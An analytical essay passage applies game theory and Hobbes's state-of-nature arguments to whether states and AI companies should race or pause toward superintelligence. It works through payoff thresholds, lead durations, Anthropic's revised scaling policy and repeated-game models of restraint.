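The third danger is to the winner's own political system. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could overpower the rest of their country as well as its enemies, which would make a coup much easier. This lowers T for most citizens, but it might raise T for the few people who would be in control, and they may be the ones choosing whether to race.

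Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their example, a country gets 10 if both hold back (R), 2 if it alone races (T), 1 if both race (P) and 0 if it alone holds back (S). (Their printed table gives these payoffs only if the column player's payoff comes first.) They say that even a mild preference for mutual restraint would be enough for their argument.

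The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that countries want only to survive. Such a country gains almost nothing by beating a rival that poses no threat, so W is close to 0 and so is the threshold. Almost any risk of war or loss of control then makes restraint the better choice. These countries are like Hobbes's modest people. The argument does not cover a country that wants to dominate. Even a modest country might want to defeat a restrained rival now, in case that rival resumed racing later. It would then have the same reason to race as Hobbes's man who conquers his neighbours for safety.

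In another of their examples, whether the United States builds superintelligence depends on how far it trusts China to hold back. The United States thinks that building carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if it does not build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which would be equally bad. If it cared only about survival, it would build. If it were certain that China would hold back, it would hold back too, because building would still carry a 10 per cent risk and holding back would carry none. To hold back without that certainty, it would have to believe that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 per cent. Imperfect inspections could give it that confidence, but they would have to be fairly good.

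### How long a lead lasts

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, unlike Katzke and Futerman, question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. An AI that could defeat today's armies might not defeat a rival whose own AI was one step behind. On a numbered scale of capability, a country might need to reach step 30 while its rivals were still at step 15. Catching up is usually easier than leading, because rivals can train their models on the leader's output or steal the model itself. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where only the highest level would stop a determined state.

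Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, ranks models on an index that combines more than 50 tests of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 other models took the lead, and half of them kept it for about seven weeks or less. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

Companies have stayed ahead for longer than individual models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but some of those changes were from one OpenAI model to another. Epoch's figures show that OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so the company's unbroken lead lasted 194 days. Epoch also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

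Another measure is how long developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best closed models. Epoch AI found that this gap averaged four months from January to late May 2026, or six on a stricter definition of catching up. It had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

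These figures suggest a lead lasts for months. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years might be decisive, so on present evidence a developer could not count on a lead that long. But the figures measure how fast rivals catch up when everyone keeps building, whereas T is the payoff for racing against rivals who have stopped. If those rivals did not resume, a lone racer's lead would keep growing.

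T, the highest risk worth taking, therefore depends partly on how soon the others would notice and resume racing. Suppose that a decisive advantage is worth 1, a smaller lead is worth nothing, and a lone racer has one chance in four of gaining the decisive advantage before its rivals respond. W is then 0.25. With D at 9, T falls from 10 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. Secrecy or a slower response from rivals would raise T.

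Proponents of racing can answer that even a short lead might become decisive if AI systems took over improving AI. Each system would help build the next, and a few months could produce a gap nobody could close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make a loss of control more likely, in which case no country would have the advantage. They admit that it is an open question how much AI would speed up its own improvement.

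### What being first earns a company

A company can profit from a lead much too small to bring military dominance. Its customers may also stay after rivals have caught up. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists users' past conversations and a firm's connections to other software among the things that are hard to move to a new provider. It also reports figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily send work to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 per cent of the text there, although open models were about 90 per cent as good. The paper puts the price of closed models at about six times that of open ones, but the prices it quotes, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens (the pieces into which models divide text), differ by a factor of eight.

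*State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter's data, also finds that price has little effect on how much customers use a model. It concludes that customers still use closed models for the most valuable work and open models for large volumes of cheaper work. However, customers pay the premium for quality or trust, and several companies can earn it at once.

Being first has not protected a company's market share. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), citing earlier sources, reports that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 per cent. Yet only 11 per cent of business teams changed provider in a year, and 66 per cent moved to a newer model from a company they already used. Businesses tended to add a second provider and keep the first.

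In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds a similar change in the market for running models. He uses an index that sums the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years.

A lead also has to last long enough to pay for itself. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI earned more from GPT-5 and its related models than it spent running them. But a model may not stay in use long enough to repay its development costs if a rival soon offers something better. In an earlier review, Epoch AI concluded that companies could not easily keep a market advantage if they stopped improving their models.

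This pressure is weaker when every company holds back. Each could sell its current model for longer and spend less on the next, so R would rise. A company that raced anyway would also keep its new model on the market for longer, so T would rise too. Members of a cartel face much the same choice when they agree to limit production, and each can usually gain by cheating. An AI company's gain would depend on the length of the pause. It might win few customers from rivals in a few months, since so few businesses switch, but over several years it could take most of the new business.

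For ordinary commercial products, T > R is therefore plausible even though no company gains a lasting monopoly. The gain may be small, but the company's share of any harm may be small too. Suppose that racing while rivals hold back would raise a company's value by 25 per cent, and that a disaster would destroy all of it. A company that cared only about its own value would accept a risk of disaster of up to 20 per cent. If racing would raise its value by only 5 per cent, the limit would be just under 5 per cent.

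### Developers with different payoffs

According to the essay that supplied the threshold, two heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, have put the probability of a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said only that the risk is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that it is "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also signed a 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

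The essay infers that most of these people should want an agreement not to build. That depends on how they value the outcomes as well as on the probabilities they assign. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent should still race against restrained rivals if winning would be more than one ninth as good as a catastrophe would be bad. At 25 per cent, it would have to be more than a third as good. None of the estimates comes with a figure for W or D. They are also probably estimates for the whole industry, whereas T depends on the risk from one developer carrying on alone.

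Each developer may think that it is less likely than the others to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that two developers both value winning at 1 and a catastrophe at −9, and that each puts its own risk at 5 per cent and the other's at 20 per cent. By its own estimate, each expects 0.5 from building alone, so T exceeds R for both, and neither would hold back even if it trusted the other to do so. If the true risk is 20 per cent for both, each would have been better off under mutual restraint.

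Others may think W is at least as large as D because they expect superintelligence to cure diseases or spread human civilization across space. *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that an AGI that worked as intended could bring great benefits, and that it would be better to have them sooner. Believing that one's own country would use superintelligence more wisely than a rival is a weaker reason to race when the rival holds back. It explains why losing would be bad, but a rival that holds back is not going to win.

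A leader may also gain personally from racing. One commenter on the essay suggested that building superintelligence quickly might determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives almost for ever. Suppose that a leader expects to live another 25 years without superintelligence and another 1,000 with it, and cares only about living longer. Winning adds 975 years and a catastrophe takes away 25, so this leader should accept any risk of catastrophe below 97.5 per cent. A leader who also cared about children, colleagues or strangers would accept much less risk. The calculation also assumes that a leader who waits would lose the whole benefit. If a ten-year pause made superintelligence safer and the leader expected to live through it, the case for building at once would be far weaker.

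Some proponents of racing doubt that waiting would make superintelligence safer. Safety researchers need advanced AI systems to study, and may need those systems' help with the research, so a pause could slow safety work too. Suppose both sides paused but later built superintelligence anyway, at the same 20 per cent risk. In the essay's example, R would fall from 0 to −1.8, the payoff for mutual racing, while T would remain −1, so each side would do better by racing if its rival held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that laws, treaties and public institutions also reduce the risk, and that these take time to develop however advanced AI is.

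Developers who disagree about p, W or D may therefore be playing different games. Suppose three developers agree that a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, but put the risk at 2, 12 and 20 per cent. Only the first would race if the other two held back. Yet if the others know this, they can no longer count on everyone holding back, just as Hobbes's modest people cannot when they know that some of their neighbours are dominating. An agreement among the three would need penalties or inspections strong enough to restrain the most optimistic developer, even if the other two would have kept their word without such measures.

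## Whether racing pays when rivals race

A developer willing to keep an agreement still has to decide what to do if someone else breaks it. Hobbes's modest people fear this situation most, and *Leviathan* supports P > S better than it supports either of the other two conditions. P > S looks secure in AI too, because a developer that stops while a rival goes on to build superintelligence gives up its chance of winning but still has to live with whatever the rival's system does.

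Opponents of a moratorium often argue this way. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had since announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Such a plan is a reason to expect a rival to race, but it does not show that racing is the best reply.

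*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares developers to cities that each race to haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy agents, and a city cannot find out what is in its own by watching other cities pull theirs. The comparison leaves out the strongest reason for racing, which is that a developer that builds nothing could still die in a catastrophe its rival causes, even though a city that leaves its horse outside is safe from whatever is in it.

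### The risk a second racer adds

In the model that produced the 10 per cent threshold, if the rival races, racing has a payoff (1 − p)(W − L)/2 higher than holding back. With W at 1, L at −1 and a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe (p), the difference is 0.8. It stays above zero unless catastrophe is certain, because the model assumes that only the first system matters and that it is equally dangerous whether one side races or both. P > S therefore depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no risk.

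There are several reasons to doubt that racing pays when rivals race. Two close rivals have less time for testing than a lone developer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that competition also favours systems that act more independently and are therefore more dangerous. Finally, the losing side may still finish its system, which would create a second risk of catastrophe.

The calculation that follows extends the same model and is an illustration, not a published result. Let p1 be the risk of catastrophe if one side races and p2 the risk if both do. Let losing cost W, so that it is as bad as winning is good. Two racers have equal chances of finishing first, so their possible gains and losses cancel out and P = −p2D. A side that holds back against a racer gets S = −(1 − p1)W − p1D. Holding back is better when

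p2 − p1 > (1 − p1)W / D.

With W at 1, D at 9 and p1 at 20 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.8/9, or about 8.9 percentage points.

| Risk with one racer | Risk with two | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Assurance game |
| 20% | 30% | −1 | 0 | −2.7 | −2.6 | Harmony |
| 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.4 | Chicken |

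If a second racer raises the risk from 20 to 30 per cent, restraint is the dominant strategy, because each side would rather lose to a racer than join it, and neither wants to race alone. If a second racer raises the risk from 5 to 20 per cent, each side wants to be the only racer but would hold back if its rival were certain to race. Both therefore have a reason to appear committed to racing, but if both do commit, they get the outcome each likes least.

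How much risk a second racer adds depends largely on what the winner does. Suppose both sides finish their systems and each system has an independent chance p1 of causing a catastrophe. Two systems with a 20 per cent risk each then produce a combined risk of 36 per cent, well over the 28.9 per cent above which holding back is better against a racer. Under this assumption, holding back is better against a racer whenever p1 is above W/D, or 11.1 per cent, and better against a restrained rival whenever p1 is above 10 per cent. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could stop the loser from finishing, which would remove the extra risk from a second system. People who expect the winner to dominate therefore have less reason to worry about this added risk and more reason to worry about losing.

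Fear of losing matters much more when the rival races than when it holds back. If losing is worth −5 instead of −1, holding back is better only if a second racer adds more than about 34 percentage points to a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, racing is better unless a catastrophe is certain.

### Grace's three races

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes three games that people might mean by an AI race. In the arms race, a side loses 1 by building, but if it builds alone it takes everything the other side has, which is worth 10. In the "suicide race", if either side builds, everything is destroyed, so both sides lose 10 and each builder loses another 1. The "safety-or-suicide race" has a 50 per cent chance of each of these two results.

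| Race | Chance of destruction if anyone builds | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0% | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Assurance game |
| Suicide race | 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 | Harmony |

With these payoffs, a side should stop racing against a restrained rival once the chance of destruction passes 45 per cent, but should keep racing against a racer until it passes 90 per cent. The second figure is so high because a side that holds back against a racer loses 10 whether its rival robs it or destroys the world, and saves only the research cost of 1. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the cost of research. The numbers do show, as she argues, that an AI race is not obviously an arms race. They also show that P > S is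 hard to overturn when a player treats defeat as equivalent to extinction.

A side that holds back can work on safety instead. Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between capabilities and safety, and one side's safety work partly protects the other. In her example, the rival puts everything into capabilities. A system built without any safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival would also make slightly worse use of success. If a side moves entirely to safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50 per cent to zero, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival. Grace finds that the side should still put everything into safety, because giving the likely winner the benefit of half that work is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system.

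The same effect can reverse P > S in the simpler model. With W at 1, D at 9 and a 20 per cent risk from either side, mutual racing is worth −1.8. If a side that held back could cut its rival's risk to 10 per cent, S would also be −1.8, and any larger cut would make restraint the better choice. This works only if the rival uses the safety research. Grace recounts an exchange in which a friend doubts that it would, and adds that the rival's values may be worse and could become permanent. Grace allows for both possibilities in her example but assumes that the difference in values is small. A government that expects a rival to impose lasting tyranny would reject that assumption.

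### When two states can pause

In a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be before a state should pause. In their model, two states each choose either to race, continuing with standard safety, or to pause, putting safety first. A state may win safely, lose safely or suffer a catastrophe along with its rival. The result depends on five quantities.

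- **Δ** is the front-runner's lead in capability, which combines computing power, research progress and the size of its economy.
- **a** is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − a. (Roussel and colleagues write this as W.)
- **C** is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1.
- **σ** is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead or extra speed improves a state's odds of winning.
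- **s** is the chance that the winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

The 15 per cent risk from racing is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave outcomes this bad at least a 10 per cent chance.

If a state's chance of winning is h, its own safety level is sᵢ and its rival's is sⱼ, its expected payoff is

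h[sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + (1 − h)[sⱼ(1 − a) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

When both states make the same choice, the front-runner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is a half if the two are equal. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds are multiplied by about 4.5. If the two states are equal, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent, and the pausing state's falls to 18 per cent.

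Let ℓ be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, pausing is better when

C > aℓ(1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1.

If its rival races, pausing is better when

C > saℓ(e^B − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

For equal states in a winner-takes-all race (a = 1) with σ at 0.1, racing dominates if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing dominates if a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, each state should do what it expects the other to do.

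| Cost of catastrophe, C | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Assurance game |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

Roussel and colleagues call these situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. When one state is ahead, a fourth can occur, Subversion, in which the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. With Δ at 0.2, the front-runner has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice, and 62 per cent if only the laggard races. The front-runner can therefore pause and still be more likely to win, while the laggard's best chance of winning comes from racing. Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Above 3.6 the laggard pauses too, so a clear lead can produce a mutual pause at a much lower C than equal states would need to pause without trusting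 each other. Below 1.4 both race, but the front-runner would pause if the laggard did, so Preemption includes games that are not prisoner's dilemmas.

The figure of 8.9 depends on an unusual kind of pause, in which a state slows down but keeps developing and still has an 18 per cent chance of beating an equal rival that races. If the pausing state wins, its system is safe, so its pause lowers the overall risk from 15 per cent to about 12.3 per cent. A second racer therefore adds 2.7 points. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, its pause would leave the risk at 15 per cent, and racing would be better against a racer however large C was. The model supports careful development against a reckless rival, which differs from the moratorium that campaigners have in mind.

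Careful development also achieves less when racing means taking larger risks for more speed. If a racing state's s is 0.5 instead of 0.85, an equal state that pauses has less than a 1 per cent chance of winning, and the threshold for pausing against a racer rises from 8.9 to about 73. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the original thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But one of the two states always wins in their formula, so σ measures how far speed and capability determine the winner.

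They acknowledge that the race in their model stops when somebody wins, whereas a real loser might keep building. If the loser did, a second racer would be much more dangerous. With independent risks, the total risk would be about 28 per cent if both states finished their systems, compared with 15 per cent for a single racer.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm of a catastrophe is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the government safety institutes founded since. This is good evidence that more people take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that any government considers a catastrophe 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, let alone 8.9 times, because none of it compares the two.

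### Staying at the frontier for the sake of safety

Some developers say that they make the race safer by taking part. Grace's essay for Time describes the worry that if a safer lab pauses, the future may be in the hands of a more reckless one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, argues similarly that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace and the more careful ones could no longer do their safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

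According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had previously committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, and the main reason it gave for revising that policy in February 2026 was a collective action problem. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

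This argument goes further than P > S. A developer that races for the prize can admit that its racing makes a catastrophe more likely, whereas the careful developer claims that its racing makes one less likely, so that p2 is lower than p1. If that is true, the careful developer should race against a reckless rival even if it has no interest in winning.

Whether it is true depends on the same factors as the earlier calculation. Suppose a reckless developer working alone has a 30 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe. A careful developer with a 10 per cent risk then joins the race, and each has an equal chance of winning.

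| What happens when the careful developer joins | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Only the winner's system matters, and neither developer changes its behaviour | 20% |
| Only the winner's system matters, but competition adds 10 points to each developer's risk | 30% |
| Both finish their systems, with independent risks | 37% |

The careful developer's system helps only if it keeps the reckless one from being built or doing harm, and only if the developer's presence does not speed up the race too much. The developer could also help by discovering safety methods that its rivals adopt, or by persuading governments to regulate every developer. These other benefits do not depend on finishing first, but Anthropic argues that a developer cannot provide them once it has fallen behind.

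Grace objects that it is futile for the more safety-minded team to win if it doesn't know how to make its system safe enough. In the example, the careful developer's 10 per cent is an assumption, possibly the developer's own. If two rivals each believe they are the careful one, the argument implies that both should race. Other critics doubt that a careful developer will remain careful. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic dropped a commitment not to go ahead where doing so would be dangerous, and considers how far it broke its promises. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy was a commitment and that people should hold the company to it. Broken commitments also make it harder for rivals to trust any later promise to hold back.

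Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, defends it in a post giving his own views, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He denies that today's situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity. If he is right, these companies prefer racing against a restrained rival to mutual restraint (T > R). Anthropic's best choice would then depend only on how it ranks racing alongside them (P) against holding back while they race (S), and it could be in the position of Hobbes's modest man who knows that his neighbour is dominating.

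A pause by one company could still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments enough to make them stop the others. Karnofsky expects a long period in which developers can prove neither that the risk is low nor that it is high, and thinks a company that paused then would seem to be raising a false alarm. But he does not rule out pausing alone if better evidence made the warning credible. Anthropic took a similar view in June 2026, saying that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). A change of leader matters for safety only if the new leader is less careful, and Anthropic would have to show this for the particular rivals it has in mind.

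### What a company has to lose

A government that considers defeat almost as bad as extinction has a strong case for P > S, because it would race against a racing rival almost regardless of the added risk. The heads of a company would normally survive losing, but not a large enough catastrophe. If they thought a catastrophe 99 times as bad as losing, and winning as good as losing is bad, then by the added-risk calculation they should hold back if joining the race would raise a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe by more than 0.8 percentage points.

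But a company can suffer from holding back long before anyone builds superintelligence. Under the old policy, Karnofsky writes, finding that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because Anthropic would then have had to stop or slow down alone. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models fell short of those thresholds, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. His account supports P > S for ordinary commercial competition. It also suggests that a developer's estimate of the risk from its models may depend partly on how much a high estimate would harm the company.

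Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points to much larger sums. About 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and a third of American wealth is in shares. Investors would lose most of this money if the whole industry slowed down, but if only one company did, some of its value would probably move to its competitors. The figures are therefore better evidence about R, the payoff from mutual restraint, than about what one company loses by stopping while the rest continue.

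Companies also tend to have more rivals than states do. A company deciding whether to join five others has only one chance in six of winning, so it gives up less by staying out, though it may also reason that a sixth racer hardly changes the risk. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9, and the five others already create a 20 per cent risk, the sixth should stay out if it would add more than about 3.2 percentage points. For a second racer, the threshold was 8.9 points.

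A state or company whose rival is racing has options besides racing or holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no side on whether to race against a rival that is certain to race, partly because they think deterrence and cooperation can change what rivals do. Unlike a state, a company cannot lawfully threaten its competitors with sabotage, but it can ask its government to restrain them. Anthropic says its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if outside bodies judged the safety of every leading developer.

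## Whether the game is played once

Most of the matrices so far give each player a single choice. But Hobbes's neighbours live beside each other for years, and AI developers release new models every few months. A player who will meet the same rival again can retaliate later if attacked. The prospect of retaliation may be a reason to hold back, even if attacking dominates in any single round.

### How a threat can sustain restraint

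Suppose two neighbours repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from the running example (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0), without knowing when they will stop. Each follows a strategy called grim trigger, in which he holds back until the other attacks and then attacks in every later round.

Let w be the weight a neighbour gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. It combines his patience with the chance that there will be a next round. By attacking, he gains T − R = 1 now and loses R − P = 1 in every later round. All the later rounds together have a weight of w/(1 − w), so he does at least as well by holding back when

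w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the running payoffs, the minimum probability of meeting again that can sustain cooperation is one half. Perfectly patient neighbours who think they will probably meet again can therefore keep the peace without a common power, even though T exceeds R in every round.

The threat depends on the other two conditions. P > S makes it credible, because once both are attacking, a neighbour who stops alone does worse. R > P gives each a reason to heed it, because mutual attack is worse for him than mutual restraint. In deadlock, where P exceeds R, the formula gives a number above 1, which w can never reach.

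Players still need to trust each other when the game is repeated. Schaefer and Sohn, citing the philosopher Brian Skyrms, note that a prisoner's dilemma repeated for ever is essentially an assurance game. The table shows this for neighbours who choose at the start between grim trigger (restraint) and attacking in every round. The payoffs are weighted totals over all rounds.

| Weight on the next round | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed to choose grim trigger |
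|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.7 | 4 | 2.7 | 0.7 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 0.75 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 6 | Assurance game | More than 50% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 30 | 20 | 18 | Assurance game | More than 20% |

When the future matters a great deal, a neighbour needs only a little confidence that others will cooperate, because he risks one bad round for the chance of a lasting peace. But he does need some. Zenzinger, in *Critical Notice*, describes a person who holds back first and then copies his partner's last move, living among three people who always attack. Each of the three takes advantage of him once, and he never makes up the loss. In the experiment in *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) removed this kind of doubt by having subjects play against robots that they knew used grim trigger, so whether cooperation was worthwhile depended on the chance of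 another round.

### Games with and without a known end

Suppose instead that both neighbours know they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither can threaten to retaliate later, so both attack. In the ninth, each knows that the other will attack in the tenth whatever happens, so holding back earns no reward and both attack again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so both attack in all ten.

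The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that the neighbours need to know only an upper limit on the number of rounds, not the exact number. Nobody lives to be 200, so two neighbours who meet once a day cannot meet more than 73,000 times, and they could reason backwards from that limit. Jiborn and Rabinowicz (2003), in *Reconsidering the Foole's Rejoinder*, reply that the assumption of a known limit stops being plausible once it is precise enough for the argument to work, but they then rebuild the argument on weaker assumptions.

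Backward induction also requires each neighbour to trust the other to reason this way at every step. After fifty peaceful rounds, each has good evidence that the other does not. Some critics therefore deny that even ideally rational players would expect an attack after a history of cooperation. Sobel, in *Backward-Induction Arguments* (1993), defends the argument for ideal players but stresses that it has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect ones.

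If the game has no known end, sufficiently patient players can sustain any pattern in which each gets, on average, more than he could secure by himself. This result is called the folk theorem. In the running example, each neighbour can secure 2 by always attacking. Permanent peace qualifies because it gives each of them 3. A kind of tribute also qualifies, in which one neighbour raids the other every fourth round and both hold back the rest of the time. The raider averages 3.25 and the victim 2.25. The victim puts up with the raids because resisting would start a permanent war, which is also an equilibrium and gives each neighbour only 2 a round.

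Schaefer and Sohn conclude that modeling the natural condition as an endlessly repeated game can rule out some outcomes but does not predict either war or peace. Like Moehler's assurance game, the repeated game therefore cannot establish Hobbes's claim that war is inevitable.

### Kavka, Hampton and the Foole

Kavka modelled the natural condition as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Schaefer and Sohn consider this more realistic than a single round because it gives people reputations to protect. But they argue that it keeps the main faults of the one-shot game, since everyone still has the same preferences and doubt plays no part. If people know an upper limit on the number of rounds, backward induction also makes the game almost the same as the one-shot version. Without a known limit, Kavka's model needs another reason for them to fight.

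The philosopher Jean Hampton treated the game as endless, so she had to explain why people would still fail to cooperate. She argued that many people are too short-sighted to value long-term cooperation, and that the rest refuse to cooperate for fear of meeting them. Schaefer and Sohn object that violence would then break out only when foolish people were involved, which Hobbes never seems to say. Zenzinger adds that people who ignore the future could hardly bargain over who should rule them, or vote tactically to choose a ruler. The natural condition would therefore have to contain enough short-sighted people to cause a war, but few enough for the others to set up a sovereign and control them.

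Hobbes appeals to the future in his reply to the Foole. He considers a man whose partner in a covenant has already done his part. Hobbes argues that nobody can survive alone in a state of war, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks his word shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, and no group will then accept or keep him except by mistake. If a group casts him out, "he perisheth", and he cannot rely on other people's mistakes to keep him safe.

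In a repeated game, the Foole gives up all future help for a single gain, because everyone who hears about the breach punishes him, not only the person he cheated. Suppose that cheating earns 4 once, membership of a confederacy is worth 3 a round, and life as an outcast is worth 0. A member should then keep his word if he values the next round at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 0), or one quarter, as much as the current one. If he values it 0.9 times as much, he should keep his word even when the chance of being caught each time he cheats is only 4 per cent.

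This reply could undermine Hobbes's case for a sovereign. If people can keep covenants for fear of losing their confederates, confederacies might grow until they could keep the peace without one. Hobbes answers in chapter 17 that small groups are never secure, because a few extra men on either side can decide a battle, and that large groups with no common power disagree about what to do and end up fighting one another. On this account, repetition produces alliances at war with each other. His remark about kings and their spies describes a similar situation.

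The reply is also weaker when applied to attacks. A man who attacks a stranger has not betrayed any confederate, and the stranger may not survive to punish him. Hobbes's anticipating man is in effect trying to end the game. Suppose that an attack on a neighbour who holds back has a probability k of finishing him, after which the attacker lives in peace and gets 3 a round. The weight needed to sustain restraint is then

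w ≥ 1 / (2 − k).

If k is zero, this is one half, as before. It rises to two thirds if an attack succeeds half the time, and to about 91 per cent if an attack succeeds nine times in ten. If an attack always succeeds, the threat never works. The victim's friends might avenge him, which would lower these figures. But the one-shot matrix fits Hobbes's natural condition best where a surprise attack is most likely to be final.

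Models that drop the assumption of perfect reasoning do not settle the question either. In *War or peace?*, people can end up at peace or at war, depending on where they start.

### How many rounds the AI race has

AI developers, like neighbours, seem to expect to meet again. The typical leading model stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. If a round lasts that long, a company that values money a year from now 10 per cent less than money today gives the next round a weight of about 0.99. Impatience therefore does not undermine a threat that needs a weight of only one half.

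A bigger obstacle is that developers can see only some of each other's moves. A company can test a rival's new model the day it comes out, but it cannot easily tell which safety tests the rival skipped or whether the rival is secretly training something larger. The race might also have a last round that nobody recognizes in advance, in which one developer builds a system powerful enough to stop the others from responding.

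Abraham and colleagues add this last round to their one-shot model. They note that AGI arrives only once, which the standard repeated game leaves out. In their version, two countries choose between baseline and accelerated development in each round, and AGI has a fixed chance of arriving. When it arrives, the game ends with the payoffs of the one-shot model. Until then, each country earns an interim return on its progress.

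In the simplest form of this model, each country chooses one course for the whole race, so neither can threaten to retaliate if the other accelerates. The interim returns are added to the final payoffs. These returns make restraint easier to sustain only if each country gains more in the meantime when both keep to baseline development than when it accelerates alone. This is hard to believe if faster progress brings better products and weapons.

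Abraham and colleagues then let the countries use grim trigger. In the earlier example, with a shared cost of 1, T was 7, R was 6, P was 5 and S was 3, so the one-shot game was a prisoner's dilemma. Without interim returns, a country that accelerates alone gets T if AGI arrives in that round. If it doesn't, the rival accelerates too and the country can expect only P. Their formula reduces to the one for Hobbes's neighbours, where the weight is now the chance that AGI does not arrive in a round. Restraint is an equilibrium if this chance is at least (7 − 6)/(7 − 5), which is again one half.

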